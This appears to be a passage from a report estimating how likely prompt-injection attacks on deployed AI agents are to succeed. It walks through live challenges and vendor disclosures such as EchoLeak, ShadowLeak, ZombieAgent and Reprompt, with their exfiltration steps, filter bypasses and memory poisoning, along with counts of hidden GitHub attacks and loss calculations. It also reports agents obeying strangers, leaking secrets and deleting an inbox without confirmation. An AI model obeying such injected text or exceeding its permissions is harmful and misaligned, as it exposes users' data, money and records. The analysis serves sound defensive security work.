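
The study describes eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, carried out destructive actions on their own systems and used computing resources without limit. Shapira's summary of the project lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour.

The researchers tried whatever they liked, so the study can't provide a success rate, but it is useful for finding problems that a fixed test doesn't include, especially those that involve several people or develop over days. The agents' obedience to non-owners matches LivePI's group-chat result. Both studies used OpenClaw, so that software may be partly responsible. The agents also had unusually broad permissions. A firm that gives its assistant access to only one mailbox and one database would rule out some of these failures.

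### Six thousand emails to one assistant

The most encouraging live result comes from HackMyClaw, a public challenge in which software developer Fernando Irarrázaval published the email address of his OpenClaw assistant and invited anyone to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. Irarrázaval (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that more than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of instructions against injection. Willison (2026) called the outcome surprising.

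If the emails had been 6,000 independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, the 95 percent upper limit for that chance would be about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. The real limit is higher, for several reasons:

- Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply to emails, because thousands of replies would have cost too much. It was able to reply, but an attacker first had to talk it out of this instruction.
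- Without replies, the attackers learned nothing from their failures. Most tried once or sent variations blindly, and Irarrázaval himself considers twenty emails of back-and-forth more dangerous than twenty single attempts.
- The assistant at first handled emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it suspicious of everything after them. He later changed the set-up so that it read each email separately.
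- After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise".

Irarrázaval's earlier account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), describes a problem that the later one leaves out. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails that looked like injections, and he had to restart it several times. A skipped email is a weak test of whether the agent would obey the contents. According to Toolhalla's *Prompt Injection Deployment Boundary Checklist* (2026), Irarrázaval started deleting the memory files before each check and reran earlier messages, which may have partly fixed the problem.

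LivePI tested Opus 4.6 in the same assistant software as HackMyClaw. One of 50 emails succeeded, but the user had asked for replies, and the attackers had five goals instead of one. All 15 group-chat attacks worked. HackMyClaw is good evidence that Opus 4.6 would not give up a protected file to a stranger's first email, but the same assistant might have obeyed the same stranger in a group chat.

The challenge's flood of messages also led Google to suspend the assistant's email account for three days, and the model's fees came to more than $500. A firm whose assistant reads every incoming email could lose its mailbox and a good deal of money to an attacker, even if every injection fails.

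### What a test account leaves out

LivePI uses the same request, written by the researchers, in place of a real user every time, so it doesn't test how people react when the assistant does something strange. Real people may catch an attack early, or they may make it worse by approving a request they haven't read. Their accounts are also fuller and messier than test accounts. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) describes a case that involved no attacker. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had used an OpenClaw agent on a small practice inbox for weeks without trouble. On her real inbox, it began deleting messages although she had told it to confirm before acting, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. The story rests on her own posts, and PC Gamer acknowledges that it may not be true. If it is true, weeks of success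 on the practice inbox were a poor guide to how the agent would behave on her real one.

Test data also has no value. LivePI's attacker asked for 0.0001 units of Solana's currency, a trivial sum. An agent might be more careful with a large payment, in which case the test overstates the risk to a firm's bank account. But a large payment would also attract attackers willing to spend months on the attack. None of these studies included such attackers. LivePI and GrantBox used prepared texts, and HackMyClaw's participants were volunteers competing for a modest prize.

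The results may not hold in another configuration, even with the same agent and attack. Isbarov and colleagues tried two of their attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host shared code and models. An instruction in the description to steal a credential failed in all five attempts on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but worked in all five on Hugging Face. They suspect that the agent on Hugging Face gives the description the same authority as the owner's instructions, but they did not confirm this. For the tests of Google's agent, they also changed a GitHub setting to one that Google documents with a security warning, because one credential could not have been stolen otherwise.

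The software also changes. Isbarov and colleagues reported their findings to the companies before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work. None of the live studies covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, both of which kept the secret in Nevan's text-only test.

A firm can test its own configuration by running attacks on a copy of its assistant that has the same model, instructions, tools and rules but is connected to test accounts. This would show whether the firm's harness presents a stranger's email as the employee's own words, which the firm can't learn from a published success rate for another product.

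## Vulnerability reports, incidents and attacks found in the wild

Researchers prepared or invited the attacks described so far. Evidence from outside such tests comes in three kinds that are easy to confuse. In a demonstration, researchers attack a commercial product through their own accounts and report the flaw to the company. This proves that the attack was possible in that version of the product. A confirmed attack on a victim also proves that somebody used the technique and caused a loss. A count of injected text in public content, such as web pages, shows how often people try to hijack agents and what they want, but not whether any agent obeyed.

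### EchoLeak, from the email to the leak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found it in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the flaw from outside the company. Like the read-only version of the office assistant, Copilot could not send email, but a single email from a stranger could make it leak internal data because its replies could contain images.

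The attack fits the five-step chain as follows:

1. **P(reach).** The attacker emailed an employee and waited for her to ask Copilot a question. Copilot looks up material related to each question, so Aim's researchers wrote a long email that covered many workplace topics. Microsoft had a classifier to keep injections away from the model, but it missed this email, which read like instructions to a human recipient.
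2. **P(call | reach).** The model picked out sensitive information from the material it had retrieved and wrote it into the web address of an image in its reply. This was not a tool call in the usual sense, but it had the same effect, because a browser loads images automatically.
3. **P(pass | call).** Two rules outside the model should have prevented the leak. A filter removed links to outside sites, but it overlooked one way of writing them. The page also had an allow-list of hosts from which it could load images. One of those hosts, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address on request.
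4. **P(effect | pass).** The Teams service requested the attacker's address, and the attacker's server recorded the request together with the stolen data.
5. **P(harm | effect).** The employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the injected text also stopped Copilot from naming the email as a source. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, so the only known leaks were the researchers' own.

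In the earlier result, Rahman and Kim's destination allow-list stopped every leak, but EchoLeak's third step sent the data to a host on the list, which passed it on. An allow-list is reliable only if no host on it forwards data elsewhere.

The demonstration shows that the first four steps were possible, but not how likely they were. Aim published no figures for how many questions retrieved the email or how often the model complied. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. The attack needed no click, but the employee still had to use Copilot after the email arrived.

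Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June. Aim gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, while Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, mentions that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails. A firm that had chosen this setting would presumably have blocked the attack at the first step, but its assistant couldn't have helped with emails from its own customers.

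*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores describe how bad an attack could be, not how likely one is, so they don't settle how much the flaw mattered in practice. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it affected a real product, but they report no evidence that anyone used it outside research.

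### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and Reprompt

Researchers have since demonstrated leaks in other assistants. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and writing a report. If a user had connected Gmail and asked the agent to research her emails, a stranger's message could make it find personal data in the inbox and open a web address containing that data.

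Radware, a security company, found it relatively easy to get the model to treat the request as legitimate, but harder to get the agent to open a suspicious address. Early attempts failed, and in later ones the agent sometimes opened the address without including the data. The final version had a "100% success rate in repeated tests", but Radware doesn't give the number of tests. If all ten of ten tests succeeded, the true rate could still be as low as about 70 percent. With a hundred out of a hundred, it could be as low as about 96 percent.

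OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that ChatGPT could then open web addresses only as it had received them, so it could no longer add stolen data to one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company got round this rule within weeks. The new attack supplied a set of finished addresses, and the agent spelled out the data by opening them in order. The rule limited only how the agent could form an address, so it didn't stop the agent from revealing data through a sequence of permitted requests.

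ZombieAgent could also use an instruction in a shared file to change ChatGPT's stored memories, so that ChatGPT leaked data in later conversations too. In another test, Radware damaged the integrity of stored data by altering a user's medical history, which led to harmful advice. The attack could also spread, because the agent could leak addresses from the inbox and the attacker's server could then email those people. Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports, reproduced the attack on 30 September 2025. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after Radware's first report.

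The security company Varonis found Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that began with a link to Microsoft's own site. According to The Hacker News, one click on the link started Copilot with the attacker's instructions, and the attacker's server then sent more, even after the user had closed the chat. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first request. The flaw did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product involved in EchoLeak.

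| | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent | Reprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user did | Asked for research on her emails | Asked for help with Gmail or shared a file | Clicked a link |
| Privilege abused | Reading Gmail and opening web pages | Reading connected accounts, opening web pages and changing memories | Access to the user's data through her Copilot session |
| What the vendor changed | OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses | OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Radware doesn't explain how | Microsoft fixed the flaw, but The Hacker News doesn't explain how |
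| Victims | Radware names none | Radware names none, but other accounts claim real attacks | The Hacker News names none |

The Hacker News also lists injection flaws in products from companies other than OpenAI and Microsoft, including Google's Gemini Enterprise, Anthropic's Claude for Excel, Slack AI and Notion AI.

### Attacks with known victims

None of the four demonstrations has confirmed victims, but the evidence that there were no victims varies in strength. For EchoLeak, it comes from a statement by Microsoft, which operated the service and could examine its records. For ShadowLeak, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says only that the disclosure was not evidence of a public campaign against victims.

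In its original account of ZombieAgent, Radware describes only its own tests, but two secondary accounts include claims of real attacks. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred". eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* quotes a claim that attackers were "already exploiting" the blind spot.

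The monitor labels its summary and reasoning as AI-generated, which may explain the discrepancy. By contrast, its entry on a very similar flaw, OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), says only that ShadowLeak "could have" led to harm. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database should check the original report for a victim before including an entry.

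Documented attacks with victims appear to be scarce. Recorded incidents were still relatively few when OWASP published its risk ranking in August 2026, and cases where an injection was shown to have made an agent send messages or change somebody's records can only be some of these.

Such a case is also hard to confirm. An investigator has to show that the agent read the attacker's text, that it acted because of that text, and that the owner hadn't asked for the action. Missing data alone is weak evidence of an attack. If Summer Yue's account is accurate, an agent deleted messages from her inbox with no attacker involved.

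### Hidden instructions on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for instructions that an agent would read but a person would not see. Both work at Radware and led its research on ShadowLeak. They searched 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026 and a partial archive going back to August 2025. They also examined the introductory README files of the two million most popular repositories.

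A search for suspicious phrases didn't work. In one month of data, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection. Nakibly and Babo therefore looked for concealment. GitHub lets authors add comments to a text that it never displays but that an agent usually receives. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text of this kind. Two language models in turn reduced these to 13,141 candidates, and 60 percent of the candidates turned out to be text that GitHub had copied from a project's own templates. The researchers reviewed the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281:

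| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% |
| Steering what an agent writes, such as its language or tone | 374 | 16% |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | 15% |
| Attacking somebody else's agent | 43 | 2% |

Even after the template check, the models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review found that only 32 of these were real. Reviewers found another 11 attacks among items that the models had put in a different category. A survey that relied on the models' labels would have reported about 24 times the actual number of attacks.

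The 43 attacks amount to one in 3.3 million items, but the risk varies between projects because attackers favoured prominent targets. Nineteen of the attacks were on repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Google's Gemini CLI project received four between March and August 2026. In nine cases, the text named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had studied the project first. By contrast, one person posted 11 of the attacks in their own repositories on a single day, as bait for any agent that tried to help.

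Nineteen attacks aimed to steal secrets. Sixteen tried to get the agent to do something for the attacker, such as promoting the attacker's projects or adding a hidden benefit to a game. Eight tried to falsify the agent's verdict, for example by having it mark an unreviewed issue as safe. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove an attack works. Nakibly and Babo still count these six as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets.

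The total is probably too low, since the study covers only hidden text and the models may have missed some of it. Hidden text for agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 items per million between June and September, but attacks showed no clear trend. The growth came mostly from projects leaving notes for their own agents. Of those notes, 47 recorded approvals or skipped checks, and an outsider could later imitate them if the software doesn't verify who wrote them.

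### Whether the GitHub attacks would have worked

The count shows attackers' goals but doesn't measure whether they achieved them. The only documented case in this study of an agent obeying hidden text on GitHub was harmless. A project's template told agents to identify themselves, and an agent that filled it in did so.

To estimate how dangerous the attacks were, Nakibly and Babo ran all 43 against five models with mock tools. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied at least partly with 8 of the 43, or 19 percent. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model performed any of the injected actions.

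The average understates the danger for triage agents, which sort new issues. Seven of Luna's eight failures came from the 17 attacks on these agents, a failure rate of 41 percent. A project that has to process every new issue has a good reason to choose a small, cheap model for triage, even though triage agents are the ones strangers can reach most easily.

The zeros for the other models also need qualification. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, so an attacker could perhaps stop it from doing its ordinary work. It also returned none in six runs after the researchers removed the hidden text. Each model faced each attack only once, and the instructions only approximated those of the real projects. Mock tools can also make a model look more or less vulnerable than it is, as the GitHub experiments in the previous section showed.

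Attackers don't have to succeed immediately, because their text usually stays online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the hidden text intact. Only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack, and most of the other deletions were by the person who had posted the attack. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so a project that later switches to a weaker model could expose that model to an attack posted months earlier.

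### Injected text on web pages

The security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injections on public web pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one instructed AI systems not to answer questions about the page, and another instructed them to credit a particular person and recommend his consulting services. Others were designed to make the systems delete files, reveal a secret key or pay $5,000.

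Sewani considers the payment text ready for use, not a test, because it specified the amount, the recipient and every step. This is a reasonable inference about the author's intention, but Infosecurity Magazine does not report that any agent made the payment or deleted any files.

Many of the texts also used familiar commands to ignore earlier instructions. Such commands are the easiest to find in a search, but developers have trained models to resist them, as Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest. A collection like Forcepoint's can therefore include attacks with alarming goals and still be a poor sample of the attacks most likely to succeed. The report also doesn't give the number of pages searched, so its ten examples can't be used to calculate a rate.

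### The case for disclosures over benchmarks

The developers of GitInject, test software for code-review agents, argued in July 2026 that most reported attacks on AI workflows on GitHub don't work in practice. An attacker has to be able to start the workflow, get text into the agent's context, deceive the model and then do something harmful with a credential that may have few permissions. The developers say many reports skip at least one of these requirements.

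The PromptPwnd report claimed successful attacks on four AI products but demonstrated the attack on only one. Another report showed a leak from a private repository, which was possible only because the owner had given the agent access to the whole organisation's code. A third identified hundreds of vulnerabilities by analysing workflow files, without attacking a running system.

The developers conclude that a reproducible disclosure is more useful than a benchmark score. Such a disclosure should include the exact model and software versions, who could start the agent, which credentials it held, what restrictions applied and which attempts failed. A score can help compare models, but an owner can't use it to determine whether a particular system is open to attack. The developers also point out that researchers disclosed the image-loading leak in 2023, when no benchmark was detailed enough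 to reproduce it. EchoLeak used the same kind of leak two years later.

This is a good argument for better reports, but the evidence for "most" is weak. GitInject's developers discuss a few examples and don't say how many reports they examined or how they chose them. They also have an interest in the conclusion, because GitInject is a tool for producing the kind of disclosure they recommend.

Nakibly and Babo cite PromptPwnd and a later report as evidence that attacks on commercial coding agents succeed in practice. They note that any GitHub account can start many agents by opening an issue. The requirement to start the workflow may protect many code-review agents but do little for triage agents, whose job is to read what strangers write.

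### Missing failures and missing victims

Even a perfect disclosure doesn't show what share of products are vulnerable, because it doesn't include how many were tested. Suppose researchers examine 200 assistants, find leaks in 20 and publish those 20. The published record would look the same if they had examined only 25, but the share with leaks would be 80 percent instead of 10. The number of disclosures about a product also depends on how many people have attacked it. Popular assistants attract more researchers, so a product with no published flaws may just have received less attention.

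Reports usually leave out failed attempts as well. Radware's account of ShadowLeak is better than most because it describes several approaches that didn't work, but it doesn't give the number of emails the researchers sent, so readers can't calculate how much effort an attacker would need. HackMyClaw, by contrast, published its count of failed emails.

Victims go missing for other reasons. The number of published incidents is roughly

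**Published = actual × P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(published | traced)**

where "traced" means that somebody identified an injection as the cause. If victims noticed 10 percent of successful attacks, traced half of those and made a fifth of the traced cases public, then 1 percent of attacks would appear in the record, and each published incident would stand for 100 actual ones. These values are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ones.

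These values are probably low. ShadowLeak sent its data from OpenAI's servers, so a firm monitoring its own computers and network would have seen nothing. If an attack on the office assistant altered a supplier's account number, the firm could easily mistake the change for a typing error. Even a firm that found the cause might prefer not to tell its customers.

Other biases push the published record towards overstating the danger. Aim and Radware sell products that protect AI systems, and both used their disclosures to advertise those products. The flaws they reported were real, since the vendors fixed them, but such companies have more reason to publish a dramatic success than failed attacks. The net effect of these biases on the record is unknown.

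A firm can count both the successful and the failed attacks it finds in its own data. It could search its AI office assistant's incoming mail for instructions addressed to an AI and record what the assistant did after reading each one. The search would miss subtle attacks.

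## Calculating what a laboratory result implies for a deployed agent

Before a firm lets its office assistant send email, it may have little more to go on than a laboratory score for the underlying model. That score estimates one factor in the five-step chain, P(call | reach), and only for attacks like those the laboratory used. The following example uses such a score to work through the rest of the chain. The laboratory, its result and every number called an assumption are invented.

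### What zero leaks in 300 trials rule out

Suppose a laboratory writes 300 differently worded hostile emails and shows each one to the model once. The model has an invented customer list and a mock tool for sending email. A leak is any call that would send the list to an address the user hasn't named. The laboratory sees no leaks.

Let p be the model's true leak rate for emails of this kind. One trial passes without a leak with probability 1 − p, and 300 independent trials all do so with probability (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

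**(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%**

If the leak rate were above 1%, 300 clean trials in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, so 1% is the upper bound at 95% confidence. For other test sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The bound should not be read as an estimate of the rate, because a rate of one in 100,000 would also usually produce zero leaks.

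Published limits are often a little higher because they come from two-sided intervals. Shaw gives an upper limit of 8.2 percent for zero successes in 43 attacks, while the formula above gives 6.7 percent. The limit for 300 trials is 1.3 percent by Shaw's method.

The 1 percent bound covers only emails that the same laboratory could have written in the same way, shown to the same model with the same instructions and tools, so it doesn't cover an attacker who writes differently. It also depends on having 300 different wordings. If the laboratory had tried only ten wordings 30 times each, and each wording either always worked or never did, as in Isbarov and colleagues' runs on GitHub, the 290 repeats would add no information. The upper bound on the share of wordings that work would then be 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent.

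### Two hundred attempts

An attacker who fails by email can try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

**P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If p is 1 percent, the probability of at least one leak in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99^200, or 86.6 percent. The laboratory's perfect result is therefore compatible with anything from no leaks to a probable leak within 200 emails.

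The formula fails if some wordings work better than others and the attacker keeps sending the same one. If 1 percent of wordings always work on this model and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 1 percent, but an attacker who picks one wording at random gains nothing by repeating it. An attacker who sends 200 different wordings has the 86.6 percent chance that the formula gives. The table adds an intermediate case, in which the wordings' success rates follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1.

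| Success rates of the wordings (all average 1%) | One random wording, sent 200 times | 200 different random wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording works 1% of the time | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Most hardly ever work and a few work often (beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9) | 27% | 86.6% |
| One in 100 always works and the rest never do | 1% | 86.6% |

Real results tend to lie between the extremes, as they did when CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times.

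Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta distribution to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. They made repeated jailbreak attempts at each of 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate gave an average error of 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low because a request that fails in all 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed.

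The attack that succeeds most often on a single attempt may not be the most successful over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to spelling and capitalisation were at first less successful than a specially trained attack model, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A firm that expects persistent attackers therefore can't rank attacks by their success on a single try.

Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe one combination of attacker, model, judge and requests, and may change if the requests do. Their method also can't help with the office assistant's score, because if no attack succeeds in the test, the best-fitting distribution is one with no risk.

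### An attacker who keeps the best wording

A tester who tries 20 wordings, of which 19 never work and one works 60 percent of the time, will report an average success rate of 3 percent. An attacker who has found the one good wording succeeds 60 percent of the time. If each try is independent, that attacker has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three emails. Adding another 20 useless wordings to the test lowers the average to 1.5 percent but doesn't reduce the risk from this attacker. Rahman and Kim's paraphrases showed that such a spread is realistic.

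The tester could instead report the success rate of the best wording, but only after testing that wording again. If 20 wordings each work 10 percent of the time and each is tried ten times, there is about a three in four chance that the best one will score 30 percent or more by luck alone.

### Forecasting failures that a test did not produce

An attack that fails once may still have a small chance of success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such chances to forecast failures in larger deployments. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular output or by sampling many answers. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm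 of its rarity, and extend the line to estimate the score of the worst query in a much larger set.

The overall risk from n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the repeated-attempt formula with a separate probability for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this risk can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the worst query were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. This is an improvement, but a tenfold error can be the difference between a 1 percent leak rate and a 10 percent one.

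The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, and their largest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in queries. These limits matter more for injection than for ordinary use, because a firm has no sample of next year's attacks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer with less computation. The method steers the model towards harmful answers and uses them to estimate how often they would occur without steering. A firm would still need to know what queries will arrive.

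Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that some methods for estimating rare events return exactly zero when the event is rare enough. They propose a scoring rule that can still compare such methods and penalise underestimates more than overestimates. The heavier penalty for underestimates would suit a firm that would rather restrict its assistant unnecessarily than lose its customer list.

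The laboratory could test the office assistant on each of its 300 emails 100 times. If a few emails occasionally caused leaks, the laboratory could try to forecast leaks in deployment. If none did, the firm would know more about how the assistant handles those emails, but it still wouldn't know how the assistant would respond to an attacker who writes differently.

### The same score under three permission settings

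The firm is considering three settings for its assistant. In the first, the assistant only displays summaries as plain text. In the second, it can also email colleagues. In the third, it can email anyone and edit the customer and supplier database. The table shows the expected loss per hostile email when the attacker wants the customer list. All three columns use the laboratory's upper bound for P(call | reach).

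| Factor | How the firm knows it | No sending | Colleagues only | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | Unknown; assumption | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 |
| The model writes the call | Measured, for the laboratory's attacks | up to 0.01 | up to 0.01 | up to 0.01 |
| The rules let the call through | Configuration | 0 | 1 for colleagues, 0 for others | 1 |
| The list reaches the attacker | Unknown; assumption | – | 0.01–0.1 | 0.5–1 |
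| The leak causes a loss | Unknown; assumption | – | 0.5–1 | 0.5–1 |
| Average loss | Firm's estimate; assumption | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Expected loss per hostile email, at the 0.01 bound** | Product of the rows above | **$0** | **$1–$80** | **$50–$800** |

In the middle column, the list first goes to a colleague. It reaches the attacker only if an automatic rule forwards it or the colleague is tricked into passing it on. The calculation assumes that every leaking call goes to a colleague, which makes this setting look worse than it probably is.

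The ranges in the last two columns overlap, but the firm can be surer of the ratio between the two amounts than of either amount. The chance that the email reaches the model and the chance that a leak causes a loss are unknown, but each is the same in both columns, so they cancel when the firm divides one result by the other. On these assumptions, limiting the assistant to colleagues reduces the expected loss by a factor of between 5 and 100.

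Now assume that 200 such emails arrive in a year, with different wordings and independent outcomes, and that the firm can lose the list only once. The repeated-attempt formula gives the probability of losing the list that year, based on the probability that a single email gets through the whole chain. Multiplying the expected loss from one email by 200 would count the same loss more than once. The expected loss for the year is $0 if the agent cannot send messages, about $200 to $15,000 if it can send them only to colleagues, and about $9,500 to $80,000 if it can send them to anyone.

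All these amounts depend on the laboratory's bound, which a better attacker could exceed. To allow for this, the firm can follow David C's advice and set P(call | reach) to one. The expected loss per email then becomes $100 to $8,000 if the agent can send only to colleagues and $5,000 to $80,000 if it can send to anyone. The expected loss remains zero if the agent cannot send at all.

The unrestricted setting also lets an attacker change a supplier's bank details, which the laboratory score doesn't cover because it counted only leaks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) offers a way to estimate the last step. It multiplies the probability that someone detects the harm in time by the probability that they can then repair it, and the remaining cases end in a loss. If we assume that staff notice a changed account number in time in 50 to 90 percent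 of cases and can always correct it, 10 to 50 percent of changes cause a loss.

Assume also that the model writes the attacker's edit 0.1 to 5 percent of the time, that a permitted edit has the intended effect 50 to 100 percent of the time, and that the average loss is $50,000. If a hostile email is as likely to reach the model as before, the expected loss per email is between 50 cents and $1,000. A single loss is half as large as for a leak, but the upper end is higher because nobody has tested how often the model makes such edits. Another 300 trials that counted these edits and found none would lower the upper end to about $200.

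Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, reached a similar conclusion for a developer's assistant that handles customer email and can access customer records. They rated the risk that a malicious customer could obtain other customers' data at 9, the highest value on their scale. Cutting off network access for the agent's commands left the risk at 9, because the agent could still leak data through email or through images in its replies. Combining a recipient allow-list with a filter for the agent's replies reduced the risk to 3, even though they still rated the likelihood of injection as high.

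These ratings are expert judgements on a coarse scale that has no zero. For example, read-only database access entirely prevents the assistant from damaging records by mistake, but the rating for that scenario only falls from 6 to 3. The method is better for deciding which control to add first than for estimating a loss.

Published research won't fill in most of the unknown rows. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that the field lacks universally comparable measures beyond attack success rate. A firm could estimate P(reach) itself by sending harmless marked emails to its own assistant and counting how many the model receives, though its spam filter may treat real attacks differently.

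### When a rate carries over to another setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers usually discuss generalisation by listing "threats", or reasons a result might not hold elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying it to another population. They use a causal diagram of the differences between two populations to determine whether an experimental result from one can be recalculated for the other.

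*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formally defines a result as transportable if the available data from both populations determine a single answer across all models that fit the diagram. If two such models fit the data equally well but give different answers, the firm needs more data or another assumption.

In the simplest case, the two settings differ only in their mix of cases, and the tester can reweight the results:

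**Rate in deployment = sum over attack types of (measured rate for the type × the type's share in deployment)**

A model might never obey overt commands but obey 20 percent of requests disguised as routine work. In a test where 90 percent of the attacks are overt and the rest are disguised, it would obey 2 percent of them. If 80 percent of the attacks on the firm are disguised, it would obey 16 percent.

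This calculation is valid only under several conditions:

- The success rate for each type has to be the same in both settings. The model version, system prompt, tools and the way the harness labels an email must therefore match, or the tester must show that the differences don't matter.
- The test has to include every type of attack that occurs in deployment. Reweighting can't supply a rate for a type that nobody tried.
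- The firm has to know the mix of attacks it will face.

The last condition is especially hard to meet in security because attackers who notice that overt commands don't work will switch to disguised ones. It is therefore safer to plan for the highest rate for any attack type, here 20 percent, than for a weighted average, although an untested type could have a higher rate.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a benchmark average has no defensible interpretation if nobody can justify the assumptions connecting it to future use. That standard is too strict for comparing two models under the same attacks, but it is right for a rate that a firm intends to multiply by a sum of money.

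Rates can differ greatly between settings. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites a medical study in which language models scored 95 percent in evaluation but 34 percent in deployment. It attributes the gap to mistaken assumptions about the task and the outcome.

A defence's success rate may not hold in deployment either. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested software that limits an agent's tool calls based on the user's request and records of similar tasks. With this defence, attacks succeeded 16.5 percent of the time on one benchmark and at most 1.4 percent on three others. The first benchmark used GPT-5.4 and attacks devised by an automated attacker, while the others used GPT-4.1, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the attacks. A firm that saw only the 1.4 percent figure could still badly overestimate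 its protection.

Multiplying rates from different studies can also give a poorly supported result. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that combining two well-supported conclusions doesn't necessarily produce another. The studies have to match in what they examined and in their population, conditions, outcome and period, or someone has to justify the differences. Their assumptions also have to be compatible, and the final result has to reflect the uncertainty in each study.

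For example, one study might measure how often a model tries to email a customer list to a stranger, and another might measure how often a mail provider delivers ordinary business email. Multiplying these rates does not give the probability that a stolen list arrives, because the provider may treat a large attachment to an unknown address differently. The second study would have to measure delivery of the kind of message the model tried to send in the first.

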